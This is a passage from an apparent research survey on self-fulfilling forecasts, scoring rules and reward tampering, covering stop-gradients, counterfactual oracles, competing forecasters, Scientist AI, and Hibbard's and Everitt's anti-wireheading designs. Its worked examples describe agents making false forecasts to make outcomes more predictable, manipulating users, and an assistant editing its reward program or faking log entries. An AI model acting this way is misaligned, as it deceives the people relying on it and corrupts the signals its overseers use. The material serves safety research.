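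The amplified bonus pushes the agent towards predictable situations. The agent then succeeds less often, which produces more groups of failures and amplifies the bonus again. When Wang removed only the division, the agent succeeded 51.6% of the time. Agents without any prediction reward succeeded 49.5% of the time with the division and 52.6% without it, so without the division, the prediction reward neither helped nor harmed performance.

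In another control, Wang replaced the bonus with random noise of the same size, which the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent never got stuck at zero. Amplified noise was enough to make learning worse, while the complete collapse occurred when the agent could secure the bonus by staying somewhere predictable. Most variants ran only once and with little training, so the exact percentages are rough, but the eleven collapses in eleven runs are harder to attribute to chance.

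These agents ended up much like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which feeds itself zeros so that it can predict them. An ordinary simulated house had enough predictable places to stand, so they didn't need a delusion box. But there is no sign that they planned this. Training may have strengthened dull behaviour whenever it happened to bring a bonus.

Taking the prediction out of the reward didn't fully solve the problem. Wang also trained agents to predict their observations through ordinary text prediction, with no reward attached. This didn't harm the 4-billion-parameter model, although random words worked at least as well as the true observations. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on the true observations still ended with no successes.

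### An earlier test of hidden incentives

In simple tests by Krueger and colleagues in 2020, population-based training often led learners to accept a worse score now for easier data later. The researchers proposed *context swapping* as a remedy, which moves learners between environments during training. Suppose ten learners work in ten copies of an environment and change places after every round. If a learner accepts a worse score to make its own copy more predictable, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next.

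Context swapping worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated recommendation system, where the learner's recommendations changed the data it would see later. The simple tests were still a useful warning, because the training methods that failed them also led learners to exploit this influence in the simulation.

The collapse of vote-trained language models is a different problem, because each update treats the current label as fixed and doesn't reward the model for making later votes more unanimous. Agreement grows as a side effect, much as Kosoy's two-outcome machine drifted to B. The collapse is good evidence that a model's outputs can feed back into its own rewards, but it doesn't show a model acting to increase its future rewards.

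### Did any of these models predict their reward?

Training can teach a model to exploit a loophole without the model predicting anything, as Turner's account of habits implies. A model that predicted its reward and used the prediction to choose its output could write the same thing.

The extra solved problem in Zhao and colleagues' experiment looks like an ordinary loophole. The grader was fixed, so the model couldn't make its judgements come true. The model that answered 1 to everything is a better match for self-fulfilling prediction, because its answers set the standard they were graded against. But it didn't need to know about the vote for its reward to rise. Wang's agents made explicit predictions and behaved in ways that helped them come true, but they predicted their next observation, not their reward. Cohen's learner would alter the software that records its score, which none of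 these models did.

A wrong answer with a high reward could also have a more ordinary explanation. If the model never knew the answer, it would have been wrong before training too, which can be checked by comparing its answers to the same question before and after. If it has become overconfident, the right answer may still turn up when it writes 32 solutions instead of one. If the labels are simply wrong, freezing them should make little difference, but in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment it prevented the collapse.

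None of these checks shows whether the model expected its reward. To test that, researchers would have to change what the model expects without changing the real reward, then see whether its answers follow the expectation. The self-training experiments didn't include this test. The toy environment comes closer, because it gave the model hints about its reward on which it could base an expectation, and the model increasingly followed those hints over direct instructions.

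## Which scoring and training rules keep a predictor honest about outcomes it can affect?

Shafayat and colleagues prevented a collapse by freezing the labels. Nobody can freeze the outcomes for a forecaster that people listen to, because they happen after people have reacted to the forecast. If such a forecaster is rewarded for accuracy, it may be able to reproduce the reward by making events easier to predict. Whether it does depends on the scoring rule and on how training uses the scores.

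A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Under the squared-error rule, a forecaster that gives an event a probability of $p$ gets an error of $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. If the event's actual probability is $q$, the expected error is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and $q(1-q)$ measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster that can't affect the event can reduce only the inaccuracy, so its best report is $p = q$. A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest report does at least as well on average as any other, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse on average. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both strictly proper. But these guarantees assume that the forecast doesn't change $q$.

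### When a false report gets the best score

Suppose a website forecasts the chance that a petrol station will run out of fuel tomorrow. A higher forecast makes more drivers fill up today, so after a forecast of $p$ the chance of a shortage is $0.2 + 0.5p$. The only honest forecast is 0.4, because only 0.4 equals the chance it produces.

| Report | Chance of a shortage | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
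|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The expected error of a report $p$ is $0.2 + 0.1p$. A forecaster that minimises it will therefore report 0, although a shortage then has a probability of 0.2. Compared with an honest report, this adds 0.04 to the error through inaccuracy but reduces it by 0.08 by making the outcome more predictable. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster won't report exactly 0, since a shortage would then bring an infinite penalty, but its best report is still false. It reports about 0.18, which produces a shortage about 29% of the time.

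The false report happens to benefit drivers by making a shortage less likely, but its score doesn't depend on that benefit. If the event were a successful blood drive and the numbers were the same, the best-scoring report would cut the drive's chance of success from 40% to 20%.

A report is *performatively optimal* if it gets the best expected score, taking into account its own effect on the outcome. It is *performatively stable* if, given the outcomes it brings about, no other report would score better. Here the optimal report is 0 and the stable one is 0.4. With a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the honest fixed points.

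### How dishonest can the best report be?

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule keeps a predictor honest in every case where its forecast can affect the outcome. For any such rule, there is a world with exactly one honest fixed point, a forecast that matches the probabilities it brings about, in which a different forecast scores better. This is true even if the world responds only weakly to forecasts. Dishonest reports are also typically the best-scoring ones. If the effect of forecasts on outcomes is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never honest, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

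The reason is visible in a few lines of calculus. Any smooth proper rule for a yes-or-no event has an expected score of the form $G(p) + G'(p)(q-p)$, where higher is better and $G$ is a convex function giving the expected score of an honest report. If the report changes the event's probability to $q = f(p)$, the slope of the expected score is

$$G''(p)\,\big(f(p)-p\big) + G'(p)\,f'(p)$$

An honest report makes the first part zero. The second part remains unless the forecast has no effect at that point or $G$ is flat there, as it is at $p = 0.5$ for squared error. Otherwise, the forecaster can improve its score by moving its report slightly in the direction that makes the outcome more predictable.

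The same expression limits how far the best report can be from the truth:

$$|f(p)-p| \;\le\; |f'(p)|\,\frac{|G'(p)|}{G''(p)}$$

For squared error, the fraction is the distance between $p$ and 0.5. In the fuel example, the slope $f'$ is 0.5, so the best report can be off by at most 0.25 and is actually off by 0.20.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make this error arbitrarily small. If $G'(p) = e^{kp}$, the fraction is $1/k$, so with a slope of 0.5, setting $k$ to 50 keeps the best report within 0.01 of the truth. But the penalty for a small misreport then grows with $e^{50p}$, so it is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on such a rule would get almost no training signal for forecasting events with probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a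 guarantee has similarly uneven penalties.

With three or more outcomes, every proper scoring rule, even a lopsided one, leaves some error, which shrinks no faster than the forecaster's influence does. In simulations with five outcomes, forecasts had randomly generated linear effects on the probabilities and were scored by squared error. Across the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced, roughly the distance created by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The simulated worlds were artificial, but they weren't designed to produce such errors.

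### Training as if the outcome were fixed

Changing how the forecaster learns works better than changing the rule. In the fuel example, the full slope of the expected error is 0.1 at every report, so a learner that follows it always lowers $p$ and ends at 0. Now put a stop-gradient on the outcome, so that training treats $q$ as a constant when it works out how to change $p$. The slope becomes

$$2(p-q) = 2(p - 0.2 - 0.5p) = p - 0.4$$

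Training lowers reports above 0.4 and raises reports below it. With a step size of one half, a forecaster that starts by reporting 0 moves to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. As it becomes honest, its expected error under its own scoring rule rises from 0.20 to 0.24.

Treutlein and Hudson proved that small steps of this kind converge to a nearby honest fixed point if the slope of $f$ there is below 1. They also point out that ordinary training on live outcomes already does this. The model makes a forecast, the outcome arrives, and the training program adjusts the forecast towards that outcome without accounting for whether a different forecast would have changed it. A bank that keeps retraining its loan model on recent applicants does much the same. But ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* cautions that the convergence guarantees for such retraining need strict assumptions,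 including data that shift only gradually as the model changes and a convex loss, which large neural networks don't have.

Engineers can easily undo this protection by accident if they choose a training method that compares whole results, including the forecast's effect on the world. With Q-learning, the forecaster tries various reports, records the average error of each, and picks the one with the lowest error. It will record 0.20 for a report of 0 and 0.24 for a report of 0.4, and choose 0. Policy-gradient methods, which reinforce reports that scored well, have the same effect. So does a search over training settings that keeps whichever learner accumulated the least error, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

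### Honest forecasts that do harm

Stop-gradients make a forecaster honest, but they don't make it choose well among honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank. After a report of $p$, the probability of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

There are three honest reports: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecaster trained with a stop-gradient settles at 0.1 if it starts just below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts just above. The depositors' savings therefore depend on how the model was initialised. Comparing scores wouldn't help choose between 0.1 and 0.9, since both have an expected squared error of 0.09. Kosoy's two-outcome machine likewise reached a perfectly accurate forecast regardless of what its users wanted.

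Treutlein and Hudson accept this limit but still prefer stop-gradients to rewarding the total score, because people can rely on the forecaster's reports and the forecaster isn't choosing the fixed point to serve a goal of its own. Stop-gradients are enough if there is only one fixed point and it is safe. Otherwise, they think the safest forecasters would predict only things they can't influence.

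Sometimes no honest report exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Forecasts of 90% and 20% are both wrong, because the first triggers the extra care and the second doesn't. Under ordinary training, the forecast would swing back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that minimised its squared error would report exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger extra care, and nine in ten of these patients would die.

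### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* keeps a forecast's effect on the outcome from influencing its score. A random draw decides whether anyone will read each forecast. The designers compare it with the actual outcome and score it only if the forecast went unread. The system is therefore always predicting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

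In the intensive care unit, the honest answer to that question is 90%. The staff read the forecast and provide extra care, and most of the patients live. The forecast no longer matches what happens, but the staff learned what they needed to know from it. In the fuel example, suppose the chance of a shortage is 0.3 without a forecast. The oracle reports 0.3, and the chance rises to 0.35 once drivers have read the report.

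*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram of the counterfactual oracle, in which arrows show what influences what. In an ordinary forecasting system, the answer influences the world and the world influences the score, which gives the system a reason to affect the world. The counterfactual oracle's diagram has two copies of the world. The answer influences the actual one, but the score depends only on the answer and on the copy in which nobody read it, so no path runs from the answer through the world to the score.

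Because only unread answers are scored, 10,000 questions yield only 100 scored outcomes if one answer in a hundred goes unread. People must also manage without the forecast in those cases. In the intensive care unit, this means some patients don't get extra care that would probably have saved them. The method also needs outcomes that arrive soon enough to train on, and it can't be used to predict what will happen after people have read the answer, which is sometimes what they want to know.

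### Asking what each action would lead to

The staff could instead ask how likely the patient is to die with extra care and how likely without it, then choose the treatment with the lower number. These *conditional predictions* have honest answers, 20% with extra care and 90% without, which don't depend on what the forecaster reports. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) proved in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through what the question conditions on, which here is the treatment. If some patients gave up hope after seeing the forecast, asking about the treatment alone wouldn't be enough.

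A forecaster may have an honest answer and still not give it. It can be scored only on the treatment that the staff choose, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other. Honest answers lead to extra care, where the outcome is fairly unpredictable and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster reports 90% without care and 95% with it, the staff withhold care, the 90% turns out to be accurate, and the expected error is only 0.09. Nobody finds out that the 95% was false. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm discovered this problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve it with a single forecaster.

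Boeken and colleagues go further and show that ordinary scoring rules can even reward false forecasts about the action that people do take. Their remedy is to subtract the unpredictability from the score and penalise only the inaccuracy. Nobody knows the true $q$, but it is possible to estimate the penalty from $n$ outcomes that followed the same forecast. If $\hat{q}$ is the share of those outcomes in which the event happened, the estimate is

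$$(\hat{q}-p)^2 - \frac{\hat{q}(1-\hat{q})}{n-1}$$

Two outcomes are enough to make this correct on average. If two similar petrol stations receive the same forecast and behave independently, a report of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.04, while the honest report of 0.4 has none. But an election or a financial crisis happens only once, so there is no second outcome to use. And in the intensive care unit, the false pair of forecasts now has a penalty of zero, the same as the honest pair, so the forecaster neither gains nor loses by misleading the staff.

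Two other remedies have drawbacks that are easier to see. The staff could choose treatments partly at random and give extra weight to the results of treatments they rarely choose, but they would have to deliberately withhold care from some patients. Or they could reward the forecaster according to how well the patients do. This would give it a reason to recommend the best treatment, but only if someone can define a good outcome, and the forecaster would no longer be just a predictor.

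### Forecasters that compete

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each on how much better it does than the others. If $s$ is a strictly proper score, $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s prediction for the chosen action, and $q$ is the true distribution of outcomes after that action, its expected score is

$$S_i = s(p_i,q) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_j,q)$$

When two forecasters compete under squared error, the unpredictability $q(1-q)$ appears in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving only the difference between their inaccuracies. Steering people towards a predictable action therefore improves both scores equally and gives neither forecaster an advantage. Competition removes the unpredictability term without the repeated outcomes that Boeken and colleagues' subtraction needs.

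Competition also exposes lies about actions that nobody would otherwise have taken. Suppose both forecasters report a 95% chance of death with extra care and 90% without. The staff withhold extra care, and both forecasters score zero. But if one switches to the honest 20% for extra care, and the staff act on the most favourable forecast for each treatment, the patient gets extra care. The honest forecaster then beats its rival by $0.75^2$, or about 0.56. The pair of lies isn't stable, because either forecaster could raise its score by abandoning it. A forecaster that exaggerated the benefits of a bad treatment would lose in the same way when the staff tried it.

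Hudson proved that, under this decision rule, the decision maker chooses the best action in every equilibrium and every forecaster is honest about that action. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. The method can handle many options because repeatedly splitting them in half finds the best of a thousand in about ten comparisons. Forecasts for actions not taken may still be somewhat inaccurate. Always testing an action on which the forecasters disagree would force them to be honest about every action, but then even a tiny random error in a forecast could lead the decision maker to choose a terrible option.

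The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters know different things, a condition that Hudson's experiments test only mildly. A small network predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, and a simulated user chose among the actions using its predictions. Hudson deliberately trained the network in a way that let it raise its score by influencing the user. Without a remedy, the network became more accurate on the chosen actions than any other version, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. When the network instead competed against a copy of itself, its accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept rising.

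In a second experiment, Hudson began with networks that had already learned to manipulate the user. Having them compete against identical copies reduced the manipulation about as much as stopping the gradient through the user's choice. This is expected because the two methods make almost the same updates. Networks that competed against a slightly different set of their own predictions improved faster and further. Hudson suggests that small disagreements reward the more accurate side for getting a neglected action tried. The result is encouraging, but two predictions from one network have mostly the same errors, and nobody has shown that the method works on a real decision.

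### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's *Scientist AI*, proposed in 2025, applies the idea of a fixed outcome to the whole training process. The system was still under construction in November 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of why it should be safe.

It centres on a predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world from a fixed set of data. Before training, the designers convert most text into records of who said what. The assistant's stock sentence would enter the data as "the assistant wrote that it had checked the original document". The predictor has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, the probability that the assistant did check. This should make the predictor try to explain the sentence instead of imitating it.

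Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on what happens after people use the predictor's answers. For example, engineers couldn't keep whichever version had the lowest error in the month after release, because that would favour versions that made the month easier to predict. They may include what happened after release as ordinary observations in a later model's training data, so feedback can still pass from one generation to the next, though not within a single training run.

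The predictor treats its own published forecasts as interventions. In the fuel example, engineers could ask it for the chance of a shortage if the website reports any number $p$, and it should return $0.2 + 0.5p$. Separate software, the *scaffold*, then looks for a report that equals the chance of a shortage it would produce, and finds 0.4. In the bank example, the scaffold would find all three fixed points and could choose 0.1 by a written rule that people can inspect. This improves on a stop-gradient, where the starting point determines which fixed point is chosen.

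If there is no fixed point, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could publish the report with the smallest gap between the forecast and its result. In Hudson's intensive care unit, that report is 70%, which has a gap of 20 points and leaves the patients without extra care. The design also includes a *guardrail*, which uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. In this case, the outcome would depend on whether someone had defined harm to include a death from withheld care. *AI Safety* (2026) envisages a similar check on other AI systems, in which the predictor would assess, for example, an agent's plan to install a software patch, alongside independent verification and other controls.

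The main theorem concerns a different danger, which is that training might accidentally produce a predictor that misleads the guardrail. It bounds the probability of this by a product:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. They also argue that $C$ is modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

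The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on the two numbers, neither of which anyone has measured. Training may also reward some ability that makes deception more likely than it would be by coincidence. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental correlations in $C$ but can only argue that they are small. Their guarantee also excludes, among other things, honest mistakes, misuse, and systems in which several predictors interact. As of July 2026, they had specified what the data conversion must achieve but had not given an algorithm for it.

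### Could a model work out the prophecy for itself?

All the methods that rely on training share a weakness, because a model that has never gained anything from influencing the world may still infer that it can influence it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this possibility for language models trained on old text. Such training neither rewards nor punishes a model for taking its influence into account, because the correct predictions for that text are the same either way. The text also includes many examples of people reasoning about how others will react to a forecast.

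Suppose an investment firm asks such a model for the price of a share in a year's time, and trades on the answer. If the model knows this, it may reason that a forecast of a fall will cause selling and so come true. To be accurate, it has to choose a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true when people act on it, and nothing in its training determined which one. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a capable model would favour highly predictable futures, which needn't be good ones. The firm's judgement is a weak safeguard. People may reject a future that looks bad, but this only favours futures that look good in the forecast. They may also help bring about a future they dislike. An investor who wants the price to rise is still better off selling after a trusted forecast of a fall.

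A counterfactual oracle is a trained model asked to predict a world in which a random draw told everyone to ignore its answer. This could keep the prediction from affecting its own outcome, unless the model calculates that the draw was probably rigged. Suppose people ignore the answer in one draw in a million, and the model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to a hostile AI having rigged the draw to produce this result. Given that people ignored the answer, a rigged draw is about 100 times as likely as an honest one, so the model will predict a world run by that AI. If people ignored one answer in a hundred, an honest draw would instead be about 100 times as likely as a rigged one. Ignoring answers more often therefore makes an honest draw the more likely explanation, but it leaves more answers unused.

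A model's answer can affect the outcome even if nobody reads it, because people may read the answer of a second model that tries to predict what the first would have reported. Asking only about the past avoids direct effects, but a model may still reason that similar models existed then and would have answered as it does. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that one should probably ask only about worlds without any powerful AI, which rules out most questions about the coming years.

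They present this as a risk, without evidence that any model behaves this way. In Hudson's experiments, the network manipulated its user because training rewarded it for doing so, so the results don't show what a model would do without that reward. Bengio and colleagues propose the most direct way to fill the gap in the training data, which is to add small, deliberately built situations where a forecast changes the outcome. The training data would then include examples of the difference between estimating a report's effect and choosing a report for its effect. Researchers could test this by training some existing language models with such cases and others without, then comparing their forecasts in new situations with several fixed points.

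## Can reward be defined so that producing the signal gains nothing?

A forecaster can treat outcomes as fixed because nobody needs it to change them. The assistant with the stock sentence can't do the same, because the company wants its actions to have effects. Its designers could instead change what it values. If the assistant valued correct answers and used its score only as evidence of whether an answer was correct, forging the score would get it nothing it wanted.

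### Valuing the world instead of the signal

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes how an agent could value the state of the world even though it has to learn what the world is like. The agent first looks for the program that best explains its past actions and observations, with a preference for short programs. This program is its model of the environment. It has internal variables for things the agent can't see directly, such as the contents of an unopened document, and the agent's utility depends on those variables. Because the agent is often unsure of their values, it averages over the possibilities:

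$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here $h$ is the agent's history, $q$ is its model, and $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal states. Observations change the probabilities but have no value in themselves. Hibbard compares this to a dog owner who can't see or hear the dogs, infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and is content. The owner would learn nothing about the real dogs from watching a film of happy dogs.

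The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has a model. They therefore write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent searches its model for something that fits.

Hibbard tests this in a world with three switches, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The switch $s$ turns on if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was on, except that one time in a hundred it does the opposite. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but not $r$. It also has a lever, and gets a utility of 1 whenever the lever matches "the variable I can't observe". A simple delusion box lets the agent replace what it sees with any pattern it chooses.

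The agent can work out that the hidden switch exists. When $s$ doesn't misfire, the visible pattern repeats every seven steps, but two switches have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off, the pattern usually resumes where it would have been had the box stayed off, so something the agent can't see must be tracking the position in the cycle.

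No fake pattern can make the lever match $r$, so the agent gains nothing from the box. Using the box also makes $r$ harder to predict. Since $r$ always equals the previous $s$, an agent with a clear view knows $r$ exactly. After one step in the box, it can guess $r$ with 99% accuracy, and after a hundred steps with about 66%. In the long run its guesses are no better than chance. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the accuracy with a clear view as 99%, which is slightly too low under these rules but doesn't affect the conclusion that the agent won't use the box.

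In a second example, the agent can see the switch it cares about but must predict its next value. The switch takes a new random value every four steps, so the agent is certain three times out of four and guesses otherwise. It averages 0.875, compared with the 0.5 it would average in the box.

If $s$ never misfired, an agent that had learned the rules could calculate $r$ forever without looking. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment like this, the agent places no extra value on continued observation. It would have no reason either to use the box or to avoid it. Hibbard later answered that our universe is fundamentally random, so an agent in it always has something left to observe. But an agent looks only if it believes it has something to learn, so an assistant that is wrongly certain its answers are correct would see no point in checking them.

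Hibbard supports the design with these two examples rather than a general proof. The design also needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies to this concern that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself while drying its hair.

Other errors would be harder to catch. Suppose the assistant's designers write "the answer agrees with the document", but every training answer that agreed also contained the stock sentence. The assistant might match the description to a variable that tracks the sentence instead of the agreement. It would then put the sentence in every answer, even though it perceived the world accurately and refused every delusion box.

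### An agent that models its own evaluations

Hibbard's first design plans by working through everything that might follow from each action, which takes far more computing power than any real machine has. It also can't judge an upgrade to its own hardware, because it would have to do the larger computation first. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) instead has the agent learn values from its own record.

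At each step, the agent goes back over its history and calculates how much discounted utility followed each past action. It adjusts the totals for recent actions, which have had less time to pay off, and writes all these values into its history next to its observations. It then looks for one program that explains the enlarged history $h'$, so the same model predicts both the world and the agent's own evaluations. For each possible next action $a$, the model gives a probability to every value $r$ that the agent might later calculate, and the agent picks the action with the highest average:

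$$v(ha) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid h'a)\,r$$

Like Hibbard's agent, AIQI predicts one number for each action, but it adds up rewards it has received, while Hibbard's agent adds up utilities it has calculated. An agent that predicts this way could learn that more computing power has led to higher values in the past, much as a person can predict a chess program's rating from how far ahead it searches.

Hibbard wants the utilities to come from people. The agent uses its model to simulate people and has them rate a possible history. But people are also part of the world, so the agent might raise its utility by making them easier to please. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator.

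One option is to have people judge by the values they hold at the time. The agent then keeps up with their changing values, but Hibbard argues that it also has a reason to change those values itself. Another option is to use people's values from a fixed date. The agent then gains nothing by altering people, but the designers have to move the date forward now and then, and an agent that cares only about the values currently in use may try to delete that update from its program.

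Hibbard's solution is to judge each action by the values people had just before it, and to add a test. The agent evaluates the same events a second time, using people's values at a later step $n$:

$$\delta(n) = \text{value according to people at step } n \;-\; \text{value according to people just before the action}$$

A positive difference suggests that the action made people easier to please. If the action fails the test, the agent records its value as 0, the lowest possible.

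Suppose the assistant can either work carefully or flatter its users. Before it acts, the users would rate the results of careful work at 0.8 and the results of flattery at 0.4. Careful work doesn't change their standards, so it keeps its value of 0.8. Flattery changes their standards so much that they would rate its results at 0.9 afterward. The two ratings of flattery differ by 0.5, so it gets a 0. For actions already in the record, the new definition removes the gain.

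The test also penalises good influences. If the assistant explains why an unwelcome answer is right, and the users' rating of the same events rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the explanation also scores 0. Hibbard offers three versions of the test. The strictest forbids a rise at any later step, another forbids a rise on average, and the last gives more weight to later steps. Suppose a trick raises ratings by 0.3 at the first step and lowers them by 0.2 at the second. The first two versions reject it, but the last accepts it if the second step counts double, because $0.3 - 2 \times 0.2$ is negative. That version could therefore allow the agent to manipulate people in ways they soon regret.

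More seriously, the zeros apply only to past actions, while the agent chooses its next action by what its model predicts. An assistant that has never flattered anyone has no zeros for flattery in its record, so it would have to recognise flattery as similar to something it has already tried. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine proving that the model will prevent such actions, and instead suggests estimating the probability that it will. The design also assumes that the simulated people judge as real people would. If the model has learned that users like the stock sentence, the simulated users will approve of it even though no one has manipulated them.

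### Treating reward as evidence

Both of Hibbard's designs require someone to specify the utility function or a procedure for extracting it from people. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to keep the convenience of simply sending the agent a reward. Their agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u^*$. A person or program with that utility function looks at the state of the world, $s$, and issues an inner reward, $\check{r} = u^*(s)$. The agent receives

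$$r = d_s(\check{r})$$

where $d_s$ is the *self-delusion function*, which describes what the agent has done to its sensors. If it has left them alone, $d_s$ returns the inner reward unchanged. If it has fixed them at 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the inner reward was.

Treating reward as evidence doesn't help by itself. When the agent receives a reward of 1 in some state, it keeps only the candidate utility functions that assign 1 to that state. Its expected utility therefore always equals its expected reward, and it has as much reason to fake the reward as before.

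Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess player that can either reach a neutral position or lose. The agent considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The first has probability 2/3 and assigns −1 to losing, while the second has probability 1/3 and assigns 1. Losing therefore has an expected utility of −1/3, so the agent should avoid it. But if the agent plans to lose and fix its sensor at 1, it predicts a reading that will rule out the first function. Only the second would remain, so the agent expects a utility of 1 from losing.

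The remedy is to compare two forecasts of the reward. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensors will show $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that $r$ is what the state deserves, according to the candidate utility functions. The agent may take an action $a$ only if the two forecasts agree for every reward in every state the action might lead to:

$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

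In the lost position with the fixed sensor, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while $C$ gives it 1/3, so the agent may not take that action. Everitt and Hutter proved that under this constraint, the value of an action depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's current beliefs about utility:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

Losing is now worth −1/3 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent tries not to lose. It can still learn from rewards, but it can't expect an action to shift its beliefs in a direction it has chosen. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking the fridge for milk. Seeing milk there is evidence of milk, but deciding to look or holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes is not. The designers don't have to list the ways an agent could tamper with its sensors.

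The constraint allows some delusions. In the neutral position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so a sensor fixed at 0 would satisfy the constraint, although the agent would gain nothing from it. In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state with a faked maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with undistorted sensors.

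The proof covers one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions open. The two forecasts must also agree whenever the sensors are accurate. To ensure this, designers need some situations in which they know the sensors are accurate. Two such situations were enough for the ten utility functions in the toy experiment.

The list of utility functions is a bigger concern. It might include one that assigns high utility to a 1 in the log file, which is Cohen's channel hypothesis in another form. Everitt and Hutter note that such a function is consistent with every reward the agent could receive, faked or not, so evidence can never rule it out. They hope it would start with a low probability. But in repeated use, if even one correct answer were mistakenly recorded as 0, exact matching would eliminate the function based on correct answers and keep the one based on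 the file. The paper assumes that such errors don't happen unless the agent causes them.

### Two kinds of tampering

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of "forging the score". An agent can tamper with the *reward function*, the program that turns information into a reward, or with the *inputs* to that program. For example, an agent tampers with the function if it replaces a software update with one that always gives the maximum reward. A self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination is tampering with the inputs.

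A small example shows why the two need different remedies. Suppose the company's reward program reads a log of which documents the assistant has opened, and gives a reward of 1 for each answer with an entry in the log. Of the next ten questions, two concern documents the assistant can't open, so honest work would earn 8. The assistant could instead edit the program to give 1 every time, or write fake entries in the log. Either way, it would get 10 without opening any documents.

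In *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent predicts the results of each plan and scores them with its current reward program. If the assistant edits the program, its future self will receive 10, but the current program would score this plan 0 because the log would still be empty. This removes the reason to edit the program but not the reason to fake the log, because the current program would give the fake entries 10.

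Hibbard's idea covers the other case, fake entries. If the program calculates reward from the assistant's beliefs about which documents it has opened, fake entries add no reward, because the assistant doesn't believe it opened those documents. But if the assistant counts whatever reward the future program will give, it still gains by editing the program.

| How the assistant scores a plan | Open the documents | Edit the program | Fake the log |
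|---|---|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| By today's program, reading the log | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| By the future program, reading its beliefs | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| By today's program, reading its beliefs | 8 | 0 | 0 |

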